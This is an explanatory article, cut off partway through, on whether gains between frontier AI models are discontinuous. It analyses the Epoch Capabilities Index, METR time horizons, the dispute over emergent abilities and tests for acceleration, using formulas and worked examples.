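# Capability jumps between frontier AI models: whether they are discontinuous and what causes them

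## What is a capability jump between model generations, and when is it discontinuous?

A capability jump is a gain in what the best artificial intelligence (AI) models can do that is larger than one would expect from recent progress. These models are called frontier models, meaning that they are at or near the highest general capability available at their release. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make most of them. Researchers judge capability mainly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks in subjects such as mathematics, programming and science, with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmark scores have risen for years, so a new model is expected to beat an old one. It is harder to tell whether a particular gain breaks with the trend, because that requires a scale of capability and some idea of how far models normally deviate from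 the trend.

Whether capability jumps are discontinuous matters for takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. If one new model can advance the field by years, people have less time to notice and respond than if progress comes in small steps. Automated research might cause such jumps. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, cites economic models in which AI agents doing AI research make many years of progress, at the current rate, in months.

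### How developers make a frontier model

Pre-training is the first and broadest stage. A neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, learns to predict the next fragment of text or other data in an enormous collection. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the numbers to reduce the errors slightly. The resulting model has wide knowledge but no particular tendency to answer questions helpfully. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, and developers have made much of their progress by increasing it.

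All later training is called post-training. In instruction tuning, developers show the model examples of good answers to teach it to follow instructions. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the patterns that earned high scores. Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks limits this to problems where a program can check the answer, such as a calculation or code that must pass tests. Heavy use of that method accompanied the rise of reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

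A model's performance can change after training. The model may use more inference compute, the computation it uses when answering, by reasoning for longer or by making several attempts and keeping the best. It may also run inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated tries. METR tries out scaffolds on a small practice set, picks a suitable one and fixes spurious failures before running the real test.

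A benchmark score reflects the test setup as well as the trained model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the scaffold and the amount of inference compute. Testers try to hold these constant but do not always succeed. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran most models in one standard scaffold but modified it slightly for o1 and o1-preview, the models where many people locate a jump.

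### Names, versions and release dates

Developers choose generation numbers for commercial as well as technical reasons, so successive generations do not necessarily mark comparable steps in capability. The research group Epoch AI publishes a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and its table contains two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The June 2024 version scores 130.0 and the October 2024 version scores 134.3. That difference equaled about eight months of progress at the pace of the time, but Anthropic did not change the name.

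The size of GPT-5's jump depends on which earlier model it is compared with. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it scores 150.0. That is 24 points above the original GPT-4, 12 above GPT-4.5, and only 2.5 above o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier.

The timing of releases also affects the size of the jumps between models. If capability rises steadily by six points a year, a company that releases a model every two months will show one-point jumps, while a company that releases one a year will show six-point jumps. The pace of releases has changed a great deal. The Decoder reports that GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, but after Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. That change alone would be expected to make the jumps between record-holders smaller.

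### Level shifts, slope changes and scatter

It is better to ignore the names and compare each model with a trend line through the record-holders that came before it. A discontinuity is a gain far larger than that earlier trend predicts, and the natural way to size it is in years of progress at the earlier rate:

years ahead = (model's score − trend on its release date) ÷ earlier rate per year

The research group AI Impacts measured jumps the same way in its survey of past technologies. Expressing jumps in years makes them comparable across measures, since ten points may be a lot on one index and little on another. How many years count as "far larger" remains a judgement.

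A gain over the trend can have two quite different futures. Take an index that has been rising by six points a year. In a level shift, something adds six points once, and progress then continues at six points a year. Every later model sits one year ahead of the old line, and the lead never grows. In a slope change, the rate itself rises, say to twelve points a year. Nothing dramatic happens on the first day. After one year the new models are a year ahead of the old line, after two years they are two years ahead, and so on. A level shift and a slope change can also arrive together. In symbols, if the old trend is a + bt and the break comes at time t₀, scores afterwards follow

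a + bt + d + c(t − t₀)

where d is the level shift and c the change in slope. The lead in years is (d + c(t − t₀)) ÷ b.

A single model that lands a year ahead of trend could reflect a large d and no c, a c that has been in effect for some time, or luck. Only later models can distinguish these explanations. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) addresses this by fitting two independent straight lines, one to reasoning models and one to the rest, so that both the level and the slope can differ. It found signs of a change in both. The report also repeats its analysis on daily values interpolated between record-holders, so that more frequent releases do not look like faster progress.

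Even when progress is steady, some models score above the fitted trend line and others below it by luck. For example, a developer may have just finished a large training run, or the benchmarks may suit one model's strengths. In Epoch's series of non-reasoning record-holders, GPT-4 is about 3.2 points above the line and Claude 3 Opus is about 2.7 points below it. Each gap equals about five or six months of progress, but neither shows that the trend had changed.

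Random scatter in the data can also look like a change in slope. Ho and colleagues built a simple detector of accelerations and ran it on simulated data with no acceleration. It raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. They recommend using it to flag cases for closer study, which seems right given how often it raises false alarms.

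### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single benchmark covers the whole history of frontier models. Early models score near zero on the hard ones and recent models score near 100% on the easy ones, and at either extreme a real difference between two models disappears. The ECI gets round this by joining many benchmarks into one scale, using the method of Ho and colleagues. They adapted item-response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams, which estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. The central formula is

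score = σ(a(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's steepness. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. When a(C − D) is 1 the prediction is 73%, at 2 it is 88%, and at 3 it is 95%.

How much a score jumps on a single benchmark depends partly on the benchmark's steepness, a. With a = 1, a rise from 20% to 80% takes about 2.8 units of capability. With a = 4, on a benchmark whose questions all have similar difficulty, the same rise takes about 0.7 units. A large jump in score from one release to the next may therefore reflect only a modest gain in capability.

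Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, choosing the values of C, D and a that minimize the squared error across all the scores. Most models have taken only some of the tests, so the method relies on overlap between the benchmarks different models have taken. The researchers dropped any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The fit does not use release dates or training compute, so if the estimated capabilities rise in a straight line over time, that is a finding about the data rather than an assumption of the method.

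A single index number hides a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, than its overall capability would suggest, and several Claude models scored lower than expected on GeoBench, a test that involves images. The benchmarks in the collection also lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so a model can rise on the index by improving only in those fields.

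The scale also has no natural unit. The formula predicts the same scores if every C and D is doubled and every a is halved, or if ten is added to every C and D, so the scale has to be fixed by convention. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reading, at 0 and its steepness at 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. The public index instead gives the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so one ECI point is one twentieth of the distance between these two models. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a model with 150 is not 15% more capable than a model with 130, just as 30 °C is not twice as hot as 15 °C.

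### The time horizon

METR measures a model's time horizon in hours of skilled human work, a unit that is easy to understand. The time horizon is how long a task would take a skilled person if the model completes tasks of that length at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

METR first assembled 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed experienced professionals it had hired to do them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would the ordinary mean. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks have no valid human time, so METR uses an expert's estimate for those.

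Then the AI models have their turn. Each one, inside its scaffold, typically attempts every task about eight times, and METR records each attempt as a pass or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results:

success rate = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, while h and β are specific to the model. The success rate is 50% when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, a model with h = 2 hours and β = 1 should succeed on 80% of attempts at half-hour tasks and 20% of attempts at eight-hour tasks. The formula has the same shape as the one behind the ECI, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty, but here the difficulty comes from timing people on the task.

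A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. The even chance of success is an average across tasks, so the model's chance on a particular two-hour task may be much higher or lower. METR looked at GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

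Charts of the time horizon normally use a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling takes up the same height. This is partly because the tasks range from about a second to more than 20 hours, and partly because the horizon has grown roughly exponentially. Exponential growth makes a straight line on such a scale, and the slope gives the doubling time. A model's lead over the trend can be converted into time by multiplying the number of doublings between the model and the line by the doubling time.

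Claude Opus 4.6 shows why the choice of scale matters and how noisy the measure has become. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) compared it in early 2026 with Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. The estimated time horizon had risen from about 5 hours to about 12. On a linear scale, that 7-hour gain exceeds all earlier progress in AI combined, which is hard to believe. On a logarithmic scale, it is about 1.3 doublings. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite that January, it estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023. At that rate, 1.3 doublings would take about five and a half months, so Opus 4.6 arrived roughly three months ahead of the trend.

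Even those three months may not be real. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Applying the same conversion to the two ends puts the step from Opus 4.5 anywhere between less than two weeks and about sixteen months of progress. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) recalculated the horizon without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. For most models this changed the 50% horizon by 5 to 10%. For Opus 4.6 it cut the figure from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, nearly all because of a few machine-learning tasks on which that model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop merely shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. But with a horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes, and Opus 4.5 still near 5 hours, the gain is a little over two months of progress in two and a half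 months, which is no longer a jump.

Some errors matter less for jumps than for the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the variation between people, would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor shifts the whole trend line and leaves each model's distance from it unchanged, but an error that affects one model, as with Opus 4.6, changes the apparent size of its jump. Changing the tasks can also alter the slope. When METR enlarged its task suite in January, the doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days, partly because the estimates for older models fell while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose.

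METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that suite and has since moved to a harder one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced more open-ended tasks and others that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

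### Why "twice as fast" holds only on a chosen scale

The two measures agree closely about which models are better. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their original scale predicts the logarithm of the time horizon well (R² = 0.85), through the relation

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

Each one-unit increase in C multiplies the horizon by the same factor. At the rate measured for frontier models, 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows about 7.6-fold a year. Steady growth in the index therefore appears as exponential growth when capability is measured in hours.

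Whether progress is speeding up therefore depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a model's horizon goes from 1 hour to 2, then to 4, then to 8, in equal periods. The gain in hours doubles each period, while the rate of doubling stays constant. Both descriptions are correct. Shifting a scale's zero or multiplying all its values by the same positive number doesn't affect comparisons of speed, since a rate of twelve points a year is twice a rate of six whatever the size of a point. A nonlinear change to the scale, such as taking logarithms, does affect them.

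Epoch AI estimated that progress accelerated by 90% in 2024 on the ECI, and reported a similar acceleration of 40% on METR's time horizon, where the comparison was already logarithmic. Differences in tasks and models explain some of the gap between the two figures, and the shapes of the scales may also contribute. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka (2026) concludes that looking for speed-ups and extending trends reveals nothing real unless the scores have natural units, which most lack.

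Equal gains on a logarithmic scale of task length don't always reflect equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI models from the pattern of successes and failures, and compared the result with how long the tasks take humans. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere it rises roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much easier step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A cluster of models crossing the 2-to-30-minute range would look like a jump on METR's chart without a matching leap in underlying ability.

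Lizka's conclusion goes a little too far, because some claims about jumps depend only on the order of the scores. For example, it took about a year for another model to overtake GPT-4 on the ECI, and this would remain true if the spacing between scores changed but their order did not. But any claim that extends a line beyond the models that define it does depend on the scale, and the size of a discontinuity is usually estimated from such an extension.

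### A worked example: OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released the full version of o1 on 17 December 2024, and Epoch gives it an ECI score of 142.7. Epoch's trend for non-reasoning models is a straight line through ten record-holders, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. On the day of o1's release, the trend was at about 134.3 and rising by about 6.4 points a year. o1 scored 8.4 points above it, so by this measure it arrived about a year and four months early.

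Both numbers in the subtraction are uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for o1's score is 140.9 to 143.7. Its 90% prediction band around the trend, the range in which the next non-reasoning record-holder would probably have scored, was about 129.0 to 139.2 in mid-December 2024. With the rate held at 6.4 points a year, the lead changes as follows.

| o1's score | Comparison point on the old trend | Gap in points | Years ahead |
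|---|---|---|---|
| 142.7 (central) | 134.3 (central) | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| 140.9 (low end) | 134.3 (central) | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| 143.7 (high end) | 134.3 (central) | 9.4 | 1.5 |
| 142.7 (central) | 139.2 (top of band) | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 142.7 (central) | 129.0 (bottom of band) | 13.7 | 2.1 |
| 140.9 (low end) | 139.2 (top of band) | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 143.7 (high end) | 129.0 (bottom of band) | 14.7 | 2.3 |

The last two rows combine two unlikely errors in the same direction, so they overstate the range. Still, "between half a year and two years" describes the evidence better than "1.3 years". The rate is also uncertain because it is estimated from only ten models. At 5 points a year, the same gap would amount to 1.7 years, and at 8 points a year, just over one.

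We can be much more confident that o1 scored above the line than in the size of the gap. Even the low end of o1's interval lies above the top of the band, and the gap of 8.4 points is more than two and a half times GPT-4's distance from the line, so the result was more than ordinary scatter. When o1-mini appeared three months earlier, in September 2024, its score of 136.6 was about four points above the line but inside the band, which gave no grounds to announce a break.

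The figure of 1.3 years also assumes that the trend for non-reasoning models would have continued in a straight line and reached o1's score of 142.7 in about April 2026. Nobody can now check this, because the best non-reasoning model in the series, GPT-4.5, scored 137.6, and Epoch counts every later model as a reasoning model.

o1's lead is smaller against Epoch's separate trend for reasoning models than against the older trend. The reasoning trend rises by about 14 points a year and stood at 141.0 on the day o1 was released, which put o1 about six weeks ahead of it.

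## Has frontier progress jumped, sped up or kept to its trend?

A scoring rule can make steady progress look like a jump, and it can also hide a real jump. Suppose a task has 50 steps and any mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes about 0.5% of such tasks (0.9^50), while a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes about 60% (0.99^50).

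| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps out of 50 | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45.0 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 7.7% |
| 98% | 49.0 | 36.4% |
| 99% | 49.5 | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 49.95 | 95.1% |

Both columns describe the same models accurately, but the middle one looks like slow improvement and the right-hand one looks like a breakthrough. The middle column is more useful to a researcher who wants to know how the model is changing, and the right-hand column is more useful to a customer who needs the whole job done. Real agents sometimes notice and fix their mistakes, so errors don't compound quite this neatly.

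This arithmetic may also help explain why time horizons grow exponentially. At 90% accuracy per step, a model can take about 6.6 steps before its chance of success falls to 50%, compared with about 69 steps at 99% accuracy. If developers cut the error rate by a constant percentage each year, the horizon grows by a roughly constant multiple each year, without any acceleration in accuracy.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

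By 2022 researchers knew that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as training compute grows, but particular skills did not seem to follow the same pattern. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models got almost no short arithmetic problems right until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then improved sharply. Wei and colleagues collected many such cases and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. If that was right, each new generation might bring abilities that its developers did not expect.

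Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the scoring. They found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the right option first. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many characters or word fragments were wrong, the jump became a smooth rise. Testing on more problems also showed that the smaller models' success rates were low but not zero. They then produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

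Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation and thought it incomplete, and some later work supports them. Du, Zeng, Dong and Tang (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of several sizes and tested them repeatedly during training. On some exams and mathematics problems, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the error in predicting text fell below a threshold, and then climbed. This happened even with scoring rules that give partial credit. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, offered a different explanation. They trained many copies of the same small model that differed only in their random starting values. On some tasks the copies split into those that had learned the skill and those that had not, and the share that had learned it rose gradually with model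 size. A developer who trains one large model sees only one outcome, so a gradual rise in the odds of learning a skill can look like a sudden gain.

All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the original cases but probably not all of them. Almost all of this evidence comes from comparing models of different sizes on single tasks, so we can infer little from it about whether overall capability jumps from one release to the next. But it is a reason to distrust any jump that appears on only one benchmark under only one scoring rule.

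### How saturated benchmarks hide jumps

Scores near 100% have the opposite problem. Under the ECI's formula, a gain that raises a model's score from 50% to 73% on a well-matched benchmark would raise a stronger model's score from 95% to 98% on the same benchmark. Judging by the second pair of scores, progress would seem to have nearly stopped. According to the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, Epoch AI therefore gives a model a separate score for mathematics or software only if the model has results between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that field.

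Combining many benchmarks reduces this problem but introduces a smaller one. Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so new results for one model can change the scores of others. In an earlier Epoch dataset, GPT-5 scored 150.00 and its predecessor, o3-pro, scored 148.75. By September 2026, o3-pro's estimate had fallen to 147.51, while GPT-5's stayed at 150.00 by definition. GPT-5's lead had roughly doubled, from 1.25 points to 2.49, although neither model had changed. Differences of a point or two between successive releases are therefore too small to support strong conclusions.

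### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026 Epoch AI published a more careful test of whether progress had sped up. Epoch fitted eight curves to each of four measures. The first two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The third was a mathematics index that Epoch built from several benchmarks, including MATH Level 5 and its own FrontierMath. The fourth came from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

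| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Two independent lines | Constant within each group of models |
| Broken line | One line with at most one bend | Constant, with at most one change |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises at a speed that depends on p |
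| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

Epoch compared the curves by how well each predicted models released after those it was fitted to, a method known as expanding-window cross-validation. Choosing the curve that best fits the existing points would be a mistake, because a quadratic includes the straight line as a special case (c = 0). It can therefore never fit those points worse, and it may fit them better only because it follows the noise. For the ECI, Epoch fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and recorded its errors on later ones. It then added the next model to the fitting data and repeated the process until it ran out of data. Epoch decided in advance that its main criterion would be errors over the following six months.

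Epoch tested how fragile the ranking was by removing observations and checking whether a different curve would have ranked first. It also prepared the data in four ways: one used only record-holders, one used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two used daily values. The broad conclusions held in all four.

The reasoning split predicted best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. In that fit, reasoning models start from a higher level and improve about two to three times as fast as the others. On any single measure, though, several of the upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well. The test is therefore strong evidence that progress sped up, but weak evidence about the shape of the speed-up. The split also had an advantage over the alternatives because Epoch drew the boundary between the two groups after people had noticed that reasoning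 models were unusually good.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools. Epoch suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at these conditions, so the gains seen elsewhere may not have carried over. Another explanation is that the data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, which may be too little to reveal a break. The other three measures, which did show acceleration, rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers automatically and developers have concentrated their training. Nobody has an equally long record for work that is harder to check, and progress there may not have sped up as much.

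### Why the date of the break depends on the method

The two ECI trend lines used above to estimate o1's lead come from a September 2026 update by Epoch AI. The line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, and the older line, for non-reasoning models, rises by 6. When OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the older one, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026 the gap was about 18 points, or nearly three years at the old rate, assuming non-reasoning models would have continued in a straight line. About three quarters of that gap came from the steeper slope, so the break looks more like a lasting speed-up with a moderate jump at the start than a single leap.

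In the earlier analysis behind the 90% and 40% accelerations, Epoch AI dated the change differently. It looked for a single breakpoint and placed it in October 2024 on METR's time horizon, but in April 2024 on the ECI, five months before anyone could use a reasoning model. If the April date is exact, reasoning models cannot have started the acceleration.

But the April date may be partly a product of the method. The two segments of a broken line like the one in the table must meet, so the line cannot jump. If progress actually jumped in September and was faster afterwards, a connected line would fit best by bending before September and climbing through the gap. Epoch's two lines give a sense of how much earlier the bend could be. Extended backwards, they cross in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning models appeared. The non-reasoning models from that spring and summer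 pull the bend later, so the best fit would plausibly bend around April.

The choice of data also affects how much progress seems to have sped up. The earlier analysis included models from before 2023, such as Google's PaLM, while the September update starts its older trend line with GPT-4. Starting from such a high point flattens that line and makes later progress look faster.

The two-line method avoids the crossing problem, but it does not really estimate a date, because the break falls at the first model that Epoch classifies as a reasoning model. Even a precise date would not identify the cause, since several things changed within a few months of each other, including longer reasoning and heavier reinforcement learning. The evidence supports a change of pace sometime in 2024, but probably not a more exact date.

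### GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 on the later line

Since that break, the public frontier has stayed close to its trend. GPT-5 scored 150.00 when it came out in August 2025, against 150.07 on Epoch's reasoning trend line for that day, though many people found the model disappointing. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released ten months later, scored 162.48 against 161.95 on the line, which put it about two weeks of progress ahead.

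Both models are among the 13 that Epoch used to fit the line, so the line had to pass somewhere near them. A stricter check uses only the first six record-holders, from o1-mini to GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. The check is imperfect because the scores come from September 2026 and include benchmark results that nobody had in 2025. A least-squares line through the six scores rises by 14.0 points a year and reaches 162.0 on the day of Claude Fable 5's release in June 2026, less than half a point from the actual result.

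All 13 record-holders lie within about two points of the line. GPT-5 Pro was furthest from it, about eight weeks behind in October 2025. These models brought many new abilities and some large gains on individual benchmarks, but the overall index did not jump with any of them.

These data also show little sign of a further acceleration. The index rose about 15 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, compared with 14 for the whole series. Steady acceleration would probably have produced a larger difference, but 13 data points over less than two years are too few to rule out a slight acceleration. By mid-August 2026, no later model in Epoch's table had beaten Claude Fable 5, and the record was about two points below the trend line, which is a normal gap between releases.

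The series covers models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's own index includes unreleased ones, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts its rate since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, while allowing that the public models alone could fit a single step at Claude Mythos Preview. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

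### METR's trend and the shortage of long tasks

The time horizon shows a similar pattern. Shortly after GPT-5's release, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put its doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer record. Greenblatt had thought that rapidly expanding reinforcement learning might produce an eight-hour horizon by then. Developers did expand it, and also completed several training runs much larger than GPT-4's, but no very large jump followed.

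METR's later estimate of a 131-day doubling time for models since 2023 agrees well with the ECI. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of about five points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon. At that ratio, 14 points a year gives 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days. Both measures rely on programming tasks, so they are not fully independent, but their tasks and methods of judging difficulty differ. The match is worse for the period before reasoning models, when 6 points a year would imply a doubling time of about 300 days.

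*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* (2026) predicted that the faster pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of developers' computing budgets and could no longer grow faster than the rest. Growth in Epoch's index had not slowed by June 2026. Time horizons initially grew faster than expected. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of that year was 24 hours, but Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February.

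By then the measurement had become the main problem. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original estimates had taken people eight hours or less. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, METR has to extrapolate to find its horizon. Suppose a suite contains ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. With β = 1 in METR's formula, the expected number of successes is:

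- 5.0 for a model with a 16-hour horizon
- 6.7 for a model with a 32-hour horizon
- 8.0 for a model with a 64-hour horizon

A doubling from 32 to 64 hours corresponds to little more than one extra success in ten, and chance alone would often change the count by that much. A suite like this could therefore miss a real jump equal to four months' progress, or show one that did not happen. A commenter on *Now 10x/Year* pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6 was roughly on the existing trend line in the chart for 80% success, which depends more on shorter tasks, where the suite has more of them.

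METR's harder suite of November 2026 only partly solves this. Kinniment and colleagues report in their title that capabilities "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". On tasks that programs can check, the horizon continues to grow exponentially, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Longer tasks raise the ceiling but are expensive, because METR needs to know how long a skilled person would take, and each attempt can take that person days.

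The models did worse on the work in the update that calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at this sort of work, though. METR's graders rated Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But two ratings on a short verbal scale are too few to show a trend, and Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. A jump in research judgement, which might matter a great deal for automated research, could happen without showing clearly on any existing chart.

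### Shorter horizons inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that the familiar charts mislead even about programming and research. Naam converts ECI scores into METR-style horizons at 80% success and compares them with the horizons OpenAI and Google found when their own staff used AI for real work. For the same models, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. With an estimated frontier horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026, the ratios rise to 133 and 177. These ratios imply real-world horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

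An 80% horizon of twelve minutes is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of its own progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The figure and the announcement could both be right, because OpenAI describes what its agents can do, while an 80% horizon depends on how reliably they do everything that people ask of them.

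Naam relies on a second OpenAI report, published in November under the same main title and subtitled *The jagged frontier*. Its results were uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a finished model. OpenAI also found that its models did worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original suite, so its own account supports the core of Naam's objection. The Google figure depends on Naam's reading of the model card, or technical summary, for Gemini 4 Argon.

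The 46% figure shows how much the choice of 80% matters. If it describes the same agents as the 12-minute horizon, fitting METR's formula to both points (80% at 12 minutes and 46% at just under three hours) gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 10 minutes, nearly 11 times the 80% horizon. On a benchmark where β = 1, the 50% horizon is only four times the 80% one. Measured at 50%, the gap with OpenAI would therefore shrink from 33 to about 12 for the same models and from 133 to about 50 for the estimated frontier, though it would still be very large.

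Naam lists three points that critics have raised: the ECI may be the wrong starting point, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible. The last could account for a good deal. Suppose that 15% of requests at a company cannot succeed, however short the task, perhaps because the instructions are wrong or the agent lacks access to a system it needs. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the agent must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones. With β = 1, this makes the measured 80% horizon four times shorter, cutting it from a quarter of the agent's true 50% horizon to a sixteenth, even though the agent's ability is unchanged. The measured 50% horizon falls by only 30%.

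Naam's larger figures also compare real work with an extrapolation. A horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success is longer than METR could reliably measure with its January suite, so part of the ratio depends on how other people have extended METR's chart. But impossible tasks and extrapolation can't explain the whole ratio. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's staff. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam is right that a benchmark horizon of many hours doesn't mean a company can give a model any job of that length.

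Whether real-world ability is also growing more slowly matters more for the trend. If real horizons were always a thirtieth of benchmark horizons, both would double at the same rate and a jump in one would appear in the other. Naam says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. At METR's doubling time, that horizon would grow by a factor of about 1.9 over those four months. That is a small change to detect in data from everyday work, particularly at 80% success.

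Staff also change what they ask for as the agents improve. OpenAI's September report describes researchers giving agents increasingly complex tasks, and a two-hour task in October may well have been harder than a two-hour task in June. METR gives old and new models the same tasks to avoid this problem. Companies could similarly save a sample of real requests from one month and run each later model on it.

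## How can a gain in capability be divided among its causes?

Developers changed several things at once around the 2024 break. To measure what one of these changes contributed, a researcher needs to know how well the new model would have scored without it. Developers rarely train a version without the change, and rarely publish its scores when they do, so outsiders have to estimate them.

### Effective compute and compute-equivalent gain

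Many estimates borrow from growth accounting in economics. Economists measure how much labour and capital a country uses, calculate how much growth those inputs should have produced, and attribute the rest to better technology. The corresponding formula in AI is

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

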